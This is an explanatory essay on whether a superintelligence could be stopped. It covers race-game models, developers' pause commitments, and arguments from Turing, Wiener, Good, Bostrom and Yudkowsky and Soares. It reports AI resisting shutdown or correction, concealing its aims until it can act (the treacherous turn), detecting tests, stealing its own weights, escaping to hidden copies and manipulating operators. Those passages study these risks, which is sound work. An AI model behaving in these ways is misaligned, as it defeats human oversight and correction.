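# Why superintelligence may be hard to stop, and when safety work has to be done

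## What it would mean to stop a superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Safe Superintelligence Inc., explicitly aim to build one, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues document in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Before these companies existed, people were already asking whether humans could stop such a system. The question is ambiguous because "stop" can refer to at least three different acts.

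### Prevention, halting and reversal

Prevention means keeping anyone from building a superintelligence. Governments and companies would have to do this by controlling chips, data centres, money and research. They would face human rivals and temptations, but not a superintelligent opponent, because none would exist. Prevention would depend heavily on verification, which means checking that a state or company keeps a promise not to build certain systems.

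Halting means stopping a system that is already running. It requires a working switch and someone with the authority to use it. If the system acts to prevent or delay its shutdown, that person must also overcome its resistance.

Reversal means undoing what the system did before the halt. An operator who shuts down a trading program at noon does not get back the money it lost in the morning. Some effects are easy to undo, some are hard, and a few, such as deaths or the publication of a recipe for a weapon, are permanent. A fully successful halt can therefore still come too late to be of much use.

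Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Countries might have excellent off switches even if they could never agree on a ban. They might also enforce a ban well but be unable to stop a single system that someone built despite it.

The best-known sentence on the subject is only about prevention. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, changed "difficult" to "impossible" and left out "the creation of". The line below the headline did mention creation, but anyone who read only the headline could reasonably have thought it meant that a running superintelligence could not be switched off. The OpenAI statement leaves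 that question open.

### What there is to switch off

A present-day AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them until the model's outputs score well on a very large set of examples and tasks. The finished weights are stored in a file, which does nothing until a company loads it onto specialised chips in a data centre. Software there uses the weights to calculate responses to text or images. Each running copy of the model is a separate process, called an instance. A popular model runs as many instances at once, often in several data centres, and the company can start more whenever it has spare compute (computing power).

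A plain chatbot responds and then waits for the next message. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and run it in a loop. The model outputs an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input, until the task is done or someone ends the loop. A person may check on it only occasionally. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats autonomous systems as a particular risk because they make it harder for people to step in and limit damage, according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*.

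Ending one process is easy but may achieve very little. Suppose an engineer sees an agent deleting files it should have left alone and ends its process. Every other instance of the model keeps running with the same weights and presumably the same fault. If the company ends them all, anyone with access to the weights and enough chips can start the model again. Deleting the weights for good means also deleting the backups and any copies that business partners or thieves hold. Where a developer has published the weights, thousands of strangers may have downloaded them, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Even if every copy were gone, the training code and know-how would survive, so someone could train a similar model. The agent may also have left behind things other than copies of the model, such as new user accounts or a scheduled job that starts a fresh instance.

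Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* argues that people could not simply pull the plug on an AI, because it will be cloud-based and stored in many copies, so nobody would be sure what to unplug. Companies do store models this way, but as long as every copy sits on machines that the developer owns or rents, the developer can find them all and switch them off, though doing so is laborious. Stopping the AI becomes much harder when a copy runs somewhere that nobody responsible knows about. The article also claims that a superintelligent AI would anticipate every way of cutting its power and find a counter to each. That is a much larger claim, about what such a system would do and how well, and the facts about storage don't support it.

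An attempt to stop a system can also fail even when every copy is accounted for. Besides escape, Amadori and colleagues list reliance and manipulation among the ways experts think people could lose control. Under reliance, people build a system so deeply into their infrastructure that they hesitate to turn it off, or cannot do without it. An army that can no longer plan its operations without AI will be very reluctant to switch it off, even if the system does nothing to resist. Under manipulation, the system itself might persuade the people in charge that shutdown is unnecessary, or make itself indispensable to them.

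As of December 2026, no released system far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and models' abilities remain uneven. But the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In 2025 Amadori and colleagues cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of task that models could complete was doubling every seven months and had reached fifteen minutes by February of that year. At that rate, it would have reached a little over two hours by December 2026. The comparison with current models is loose because the tasks and the standard of success differ, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

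### Turing, Wiener and Good

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed turning off intelligent machines in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?". Near the end he asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. In the typescript, which Copeland prints in *The Essential Turing*, he imagines people keeping machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He grants for the sake of argument that this might work, rather than proposing it, and says that people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species even if it did. He compares the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and thinks that if machines ever do overtake people, it will almost certainly happen within the next thousand years.

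Earlier in the talk, Turing agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but said that the people giving the orders need not know what will result, just as someone can plant a seed and get a plant without understanding germination. Modern training fits this description rather well, because developers choose the procedure and then run tests to find out what it has produced. In another talk from about the same time, Turing left out the "even if". He said that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, includes this passage.

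Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that an off switch might not be enough. He reasoned that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given time, but the machine may finish its task long before they do, and by then their criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car has already hit the wall. He had modest evidence for this view. Programs that learned to play checkers could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

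Wiener then distinguishes the power to intervene from the information needed to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. Similarly, a fast machine could have a working switch, yet "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concludes that if people cannot usefully interfere with a machine once it has started, they must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

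Wiener's argument does not require a machine that resists being shut down, or one that is cleverer than its owner. The bottle factory would stop at once if anybody thought to shut it down. This makes his argument harder to dismiss than later ones that assume a scheming machine, but also more limited. Better monitoring and slower operation would address much of his concern, but neither would help much against a system that could outwit its monitors.

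The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, considered that stronger kind of machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make.

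Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people almost always leave this condition out when they quote him. Good expects the machine to provide the instructions for controlling it, but only a machine that is already docile would give them honestly. Somebody has to make it docile first, by other means, and Good does not explain how. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, thought Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which The Decoder has reprinted, Vinge wrote that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

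Quotations also usually omit the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wanted the machine built soon. Five years earlier, Wiener had ended his article by warning against the naive assumption that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better. The disagreement over pace is therefore about as old as the worry about control. Good's forecast that someone would more probably than not build the machine within the twentieth century turned out wrong.

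### The argument in numbered form

Put together, these ideas give an argument that much of the present debate either defends or attacks:

1. Someone will probably build a superintelligence.
2. It may not be aligned by default. That is, it may not pursue the aims its developers and users intend unless somebody has worked out how to make it do so.
3. Above some level of capability, the critical threshold, people can no longer reliably halt or correct such a system.
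4. Therefore the means of making it safe must exist before any system crosses that threshold.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption, seldom stated, that an unaligned system nobody could stop would do damage too great to accept or undo. If the damage were easy to undo, a late repair would be good enough.

The claim that a superintelligence may be misaligned is deliberately weak. For most technologies, a possible fault of this sort would not be alarming. When aircraft makers discover a fault in service, they ground the fleet and fix it. Under the threshold premise, a superintelligence could not be stopped for repair in this way, so even a moderate chance of misalignment is serious. Trustworthy tests beforehand would help, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some current models can tell a test from real use and change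 their behaviour accordingly.

The level of intelligence at which an AI becomes too hard to stop depends on what people have prepared. A company with good monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown plan might halt a system that would overwhelm a careless one, and a society that has handed its power grid to AI has lowered its own threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that how hard it is to control a superintelligence also depends heavily on how fast it emerges. If capability climbs over decades, people can see trouble in weaker systems and respond. In an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, they might learn where the threshold was only after passing it. How early safety work has to start depends on that pace and on how long the work takes.

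Amadori and colleagues report that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term also think people could not keep control of one built before alignment was solved. On their reading, the optimists at AI companies and those who predict extinction differ over whether a solution will arrive in time. The finding deserves some caution because it rests on collected public statements, not a survey, and covers only people who already believe superintelligence is close. This excludes many of those most likely to reject the premise.

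There are three main views of the argument. One group accepts all three premises and the conclusion, and expects superintelligence to be built anyway. They think prevention is unlikely to work, so they focus on having safety methods ready before it is built.

A second group holds that nobody could stop a superintelligence once it was built, so nobody should build one yet. They accept the premises about alignment and the threshold, often in a stronger form than the one above. They reject the premise that someone will probably build one, or at least refuse to plan around it, because they see building one as a choice that governments can forbid. The conclusion still applies to their position, but as a condition: no one may cross the threshold until there is a way to make a superintelligence safe.

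The remaining view is that people can stop AI and make it safe step by step. Those who hold it mainly deny the threshold premise. They expect a long series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, with people finding faults and strengthening controls along the way. They can accept that alignment does not come by default, and they may or may not expect superintelligence in the sense defined here. If there is no point of no return, safety work has no deadline and can continue during and after deployment, as it does for other technologies.

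## The view that it will be built anyway, so safety must be ready first

The expectation that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does is mainly a judgement about governments and companies. People who hold it need not think prevention is impossible. Someone who gave a worldwide ban a one-in-three chance of holding would still want safety methods ready in case it failed, and would have lost little except money if it held.

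The best-known advocates of this view run companies that are trying to build superintelligence. They also conclude that careful developers should be among the leaders in building it. That conclusion needs a separate argument, since people can work on safety without racing to train the most powerful models.

### OpenAI's case in 2023

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in OpenAI's statement that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls each year, the number of developers is growing fast, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They wrote that stopping it would therefore take something like a global surveillance regime, which still might not work, and concluded that "we have to get it right".

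They give their reasons in a single sentence, but the rest of the argument is easy to fill in. The large benefits give every government and company a lasting reason to break a ban, and falling costs let more of them do it. An authority that could enforce a ban this year by watching a handful of companies might have to watch thousands later, and missing one could be enough for superintelligence to be built. The remark about the technological path presumably means that nobody has to aim at superintelligence to get closer to it. Better chips and training methods for coding or drug research also bring it closer, so a ban would cut into work that almost everyone wants. If people have little influence over whether superintelligence arrives, they should work on shaping what it is like when it does.

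This is a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a delay. Falling costs weaken a ban over decades but may not defeat one that only has to last ten years. A delay also only postpones the benefits. OpenAI's leaders were themselves open to delay. They suggested that governments could merge the leading efforts into one project, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. They also expected the world to eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect, audit and test any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict its deployment. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable, and wanted to leave smaller projects alone.

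An agency able to enforce a yearly limit on progress could probably enforce a pause too, because both depend on finding the large projects and seeing what they do. A limit would win support more easily, since everyone would keep some of the gains. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that stopping would need global surveillance. The limit would fail if inspectors couldn't find the projects that matter, and if they could, a temporary halt would be at least feasible.

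Apart from whether stopping was feasible, OpenAI also wanted to build superintelligence because it expected the technology to make the world much better. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company denied that it was "possible or desirable" to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI) forever. Arguing that stopping is possible therefore answers only half of OpenAI's case. The company did not rule out slowing down. According to Particle News' *OpenAI warns of potentially catastrophic superintelligence risk, outlines safety push*, a later update kept that option for when AI approaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build better AI systems.

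### Amodei's version, and Greenblatt's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, put the case more strongly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could be one or two years away. He considered stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

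He argues that the recipe is simple, little more than the right data and a great deal of computation, so if one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He cannot see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because the economic and military value is immense and nobody has a way to enforce a halt.

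Amodei does think what he calls a slight moderation is possible. Democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would set the autocracies back by a few years. The democracies could then use part of that lead to build more carefully, with common laws to restrain the race among their own companies. He admits that American policymakers have mostly rejected even these measures because there is so much money to be made.

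Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay but not with this part. He thinks the two sides could verify and enforce a deal to slow down together. The most useful deals would probably be much harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, but he thinks they are still feasible, and some simpler ones could also help a lot. For instance, each side might destroy a large share of its computing power to slow later progress. Greenblatt does not currently expect governments to have the will for such a deal, but he would like the US government to pursue one anyway. He complains that Amodei does not separate what a sensible government should do from what he thinks is politically possible.

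Greenblatt also doubts that a lead would make AI much safer. AI companies guard their models too poorly to keep out the most capable spies, so a rival could steal the models and erase the lead. Even a secure lead might be short, because once AI systems do most AI research, progress could be so fast that cutting the computing power used for it by a factor of five or ten would gain little time. He puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at about 40%. If Anthropic led by three months, he would still put it at perhaps 20%, and he expects a much lower risk only with a lead of two or three years that is used well.

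The disagreement is partly about how long a halt would have to last. In a comment on the LessWrong post *The Adolescence of Technology*, one reader estimated what freezing computing power would achieve, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. In those figures, better methods roughly triple what a given amount of computing can do each year, while the computing used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. If only the methods kept improving, a dangerous system that was five years away would be about twelve years away. This assumes that both trends would otherwise have continued. It also assumes that methods would improve as fast without more computing power, which seems generous. Another commenter expected hidden, distributed projects to undermine any slowdown within five to ten years. A delay of either length would be very useful to people who need time to finish safety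 work, even though it would fall far short of a permanent ban.

### A game for two developers

The pressure Amodei describes appears in a simple model. Two developers each choose to race or to wait. The prize is worth 10 to a sole winner, or 5 each if they share it. Losing and disaster are both worth 0. If both wait, they build the system slowly and safely and share the prize. If either races, disaster follows with probability *p*. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average.

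| | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races, one waits | 8 to the racer, 0 to the other | 4 to the racer, 0 to the other |
| Both race | 4 each | 2 each |

If the other developer waits, waiting too is worth 5 and racing is worth 10(1 − *p*), so racing is better only if *p* is below 0.5. If the other developer races, waiting is worth nothing and racing is worth 5(1 − *p*), so racing is better unless disaster is certain.

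Below 0.5 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each developer whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had waited. Above 0.5 there are two stable outcomes, both waiting or both racing, because neither developer gains by switching alone. Each developer's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do.

Counting a disaster as 0 makes it no worse than losing, which is odd if the disaster could kill everyone. If a disaster is worth −10 instead, racing alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, and the cut-off falls to 0.25. Developers who take the danger more seriously are therefore more willing to wait if their rivals do. But racing is still the better choice against a rival who is racing, because a disaster would harm a developer who waited just as much.

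That last result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer has an independent chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster means a loss of 10, joining a race already under way is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in three. So "someone else will do it anyway" is a weaker argument for a developer whose entry adds risk. It holds if the developer's entry leaves the total risk about the same, and it is stronger if the entry makes the race safer, as Anthropic believes its own does.

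Verification would change the developers' incentives even without punishment. Suppose each developer could see at once that the other had started to race, and join in before it fell behind. Neither could then race alone, so breaking the agreement would lead to both racing. That outcome is worth less than 5 at any *p* above zero, so waiting together would be stable even when the danger was small. Amodei is pessimistic and Greenblatt relatively optimistic largely because they differ on whether inspectors could detect a violation that early.

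### More teams and more information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each of *n* teams has an ability at building AI, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

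If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, all choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them (higher *n*) or they are more hostile (higher *e*), and more precautions when ability matters more relative to haste (higher μ).

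The authors then solve the model for teams that know only their own ability, and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *e* = 1 and μ = 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

The figures depend entirely on the settings, so only the pattern matters. Information increases the danger because it shows teams when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak skips precautions to stay in contention. When all abilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions.

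However, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak. Public knowledge of teams' abilities can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and ability matters little.

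OpenAI's leaders cited the growing number of developers as a reason prevention would fail. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, that growth also makes the race more dangerous, and a laboratory that enters in order to be careful still adds a team. Every team in the model has the same values, so it cannot be used to determine whether such a laboratory helps on balance. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, which is close to OpenAI's idea of a joint government project.

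The result about information is less robust, because it depends on the model's assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where a small lead only improves a state's chances. When states then learn about their rivals, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut corners on safety. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead improves a state's chances, and races are usually more dangerous when it improves them more.

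The finding also doesn't count against inspections under a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are. An inspector would mainly report whether a rival was keeping its promise, and in the two-developer game that knowledge makes waiting easier. Unfortunately, real inspections would also reveal something about the rival's capabilities.

Amodei's plan to deny chips to autocracies could lower the risk in one way and raise it in another. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state that is behind and not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Export controls that keep a rival weak might therefore make it more cautious. But enmity raises the risk in these models, and Greenblatt worries that Amodei's talk of using AI to undermine authoritarian governments encourages those governments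 to race harder.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the policy without that commitment.

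Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also noted that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. It cited a lack of effective regulation as well, in a statement that appears in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Amodei later gave a more practical reason in a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that fixed lists of requirements can use up nearly all of a company's compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks.

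Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now relies on regular risk reports, outside review, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted this more flexible approach with tying the company to the mast.

The two-developer game predicts this decision, since a developer that waits while its rival races gets nothing, but it is less clear that the game justifies it. A developer that promises to pause only if others do loses little if they refuse, and the promise helps to reach the outcome in which everyone waits. It could make such a promise even after dropping an unconditional one. Rivals who saw Anthropic withdraw the old promise under competitive pressure also have less reason to rely on the next one, from Anthropic or anyone else. The old promise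 would have mattered only when safety had fallen behind capability, and that was always likely to happen during a hard race.

Some critics come from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said publicly that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Anthropic explains its own position in nearly the same way but reaches the opposite verdict.

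### Whether the belief fulfils itself

If developers race because they expect others to race, repeatedly saying that nobody can stop may help make it true. *The Adolescence of Technology* is open to this criticism because Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A commenter on LessWrong asked why he did not apply the same test to pessimism about slowing down. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *AI race* includes a similar warning that leaders who describe AI as a contest with a single winner may hinder cooperation and worsen conflict.

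The two-developer game shows when this objection has force. Below the cut-off, expectations make no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. Above it, the better choice depends on what the developer expects the other to do. At *p* = 0.6, with disaster counted as 0, a developer should wait only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to wait, so a speech that lowered its estimate from 70% to 60% would lead it to race. If disaster is counted as −10, the threshold falls to about 22%, so only a very pessimistic developer would race. The objection is therefore strongest for developers who think racing is very dangerous but disaster is not much worse than losing, and it has little force for those who think the danger is small.

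Amodei could answer that the pessimism is accurate, and that keeping quiet about it would not give anyone a way to check on a rival. That is fair, but it is a reason to develop ways of checking. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not discuss creating the capacity to slow down in case it is needed. Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. In June 2026 he proposed that the US government should be able to block the release of models that fail outside tests for a few severe risks, and he and more than a thousand other AI workers later backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. He may still think a slowdown is untenable, but he evidently considers the question open.

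### Whether those who state it profit from it

People who say that superintelligence is coming regardless often stand to make a lot of money from it. Futurism pointed out that Anthropic was seeking billions of dollars at a valuation of $350 billion when Amodei published his January essay, and Quartz described his warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". According to The Decoder, critics also accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to shut out competitors.

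Amodei rejects the idea that talk of AI risk is marketing. He writes that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that he considers it his duty to be open about them. A commercial motive would not refute the argument anyway, and Greenblatt, who thinks a slowdown is feasible and would like to see one, also expects governments to lack the will for it. The suspicion of a commercial motive matters more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how much a company makes the race safer by being at the front, which the company has strong reason to overestimate.

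A company's willingness to support policies that hurt its own business is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. Export controls do Anthropic little harm because they mainly hurt chipmakers and its Chinese rivals. Outside tests that could block its own models would hurt it more, though a large company can bear them more easily than a small one. Anthropic has withdrawn its binding promise to pause, which could have hurt it the most.

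## The view that it could not be stopped once built, so it must not be built yet

Like Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI companies to keep racing unless something stops them. They want governments to stop all of them, including the careful ones. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the best-known case for this view. Its thesis, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*, covers any group that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". This leaves open whether someone could one day build a safe one with much better techniques.

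### Why they expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training, and that nobody can tell from a model's weights which of them the finished system will pursue. They compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because it gave them energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have preferences that fitted its training well enough but lead to strange results once it has more options.

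A superintelligence could come into conflict with people without hating them, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference (the thesis of instrumental convergence), and people both use resources and interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose that conflict. They also don't expect rival superintelligences to protect people by policing one another. Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that such systems would be clever enough to reach a settlement among themselves, and would have no reason to spare the Earth or its sunlight as part of it.

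Many critics accept part of this argument but not its near-certainty. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98% likely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers too little evidence for the claim in its title. The case for a halt doesn't depend on near-certainty, though. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10%, and agreed that nobody could undo it, might well support a halt too.

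### Pulling the plug

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a company would use its off switch or know when to. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they point out that a company that turns off its model loses the revenue from it. They write that companies have seen models planning to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived.

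A more capable system would have good reason to hide its plans until it could escape. Its operators might not find out until its code was running elsewhere, perhaps as smaller copies on stolen computers or in the data centre of a state that refused to switch it off.

Revenue is a good reason to expect companies to hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in those incidents, but a weaker one in an obvious emergency, when leaving the system on could cost far more than it earns. The argument therefore depends mostly on the system hiding well enough that nobody sees an emergency until switching it off no longer works.

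### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of concealment the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose a system has an aim its developers would object to, and can reason about its own situation.

1. While the system is weak, its developers can retrain it or shut it down if they dislike what they see.
2. Either would prevent it from achieving its aim, so it does better by behaving as they wish.
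3. Its good behaviour earns trust, and the developers give it more computing power, more access and less supervision.
4. Eventually it becomes strong enough to resist correction. It no longer has a reason to behave well, so it acts on its aim.

The system keeps the same aim throughout, and only its opportunities change. Bostrom imagines an industry in which each smarter generation of AI causes fewer accidents. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, and they are right until the systems can act strategically.

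Good behaviour is evidence of good aims only to the extent that a misaligned system would be unlikely to show it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes a test, and a misaligned one passes with probability *h*. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is *h*/(1 + *h*). If *h* is 10%, the chance drops from 50% to about 9%. If *h* is 99%, it drops only to about 49.7%. Misaligned models that are better at recognising tests are more likely to pass them, so a pass is weaker evidence of alignment.

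Running more tests helps a lot if the model's slips are independent. A misaligned model that gives itself away once in a hundred tests has less than a 1% chance of passing five hundred in a row. But a model that would misbehave only when it had a real chance to take control would pass all five hundred if none of them gave it that chance.

An AI could also make this turn without ever having lied. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI wants to make its sponsor happy and at first can do so only by working well. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong beforehand, because the AI had not yet thought of the plan.

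A system that is hiding something takes a risk by waiting to act, because developers keep replacing their models. Suppose an attempt to take control now has a 10% chance of success, and a later one would have a 90% chance. Waiting is better only if the system's aims have more than an 11% chance of surviving until then. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives this as a reason people might see a clumsy early attempt. Such attempts are less likely if successive models share an aim, because an early model then loses little by leaving the attempt to a later one.

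### One critical try

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a period After, when it could do these things if it wanted to. Developers have to devise and test their safety methods Before, then rely on them After. Engineers can study and repair a method that fails Before, but they cannot recover from a failure After, so the methods in place when a system first becomes that capable must work on the first try.

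They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. You could make him mock dictator of a town first, but the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up and deny him the job. His conduct there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky likewise argues that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion.

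Developers could try to test a safety method by persuading a model that it had the power to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model fooled this way is less capable than one that can see its real options, so the method would still be untested on the more capable one. Researchers might instead learn to read a model's internal workings and predict what it would do. But that prediction would depend on a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes a superintelligence, and nobody could have tested that theory either.

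Critics often reply that people can learn a great deal from earlier systems, and a comment on Yudkowsky's essay collects several of these replies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get alignment right on the first critical try" to the claim that earlier experiments teach nothing. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, stressed that people still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky clearly accepts that earlier experience helps but doubts that it helps enough.

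The dispute is then about how much of an AI's behaviour in testing carries over to a situation where it could seize power. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, as one commenter on the *Non-review* points out, because the move changes nothing that affects how it works. A real chance to seize power would greatly change the behaviour of an AI that was hiding its aims, but perhaps have little effect on one that was careless. The one-try argument is therefore much stronger for scheming than for other faults, though it still has some force for those, since Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without any scheming.

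### Space probes, a reactor and a line of forts

Most of *Irretrievability* is about cases where competent people had one try and failed. The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio so that engineers could deal with faults like this. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact. A plan to correct an AI after release has the same weakness, because a fault may affect the part that accepts correction.

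NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but those tests did not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

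The third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion for at least three days, giving them time to move troops. In 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than that, and France fell.

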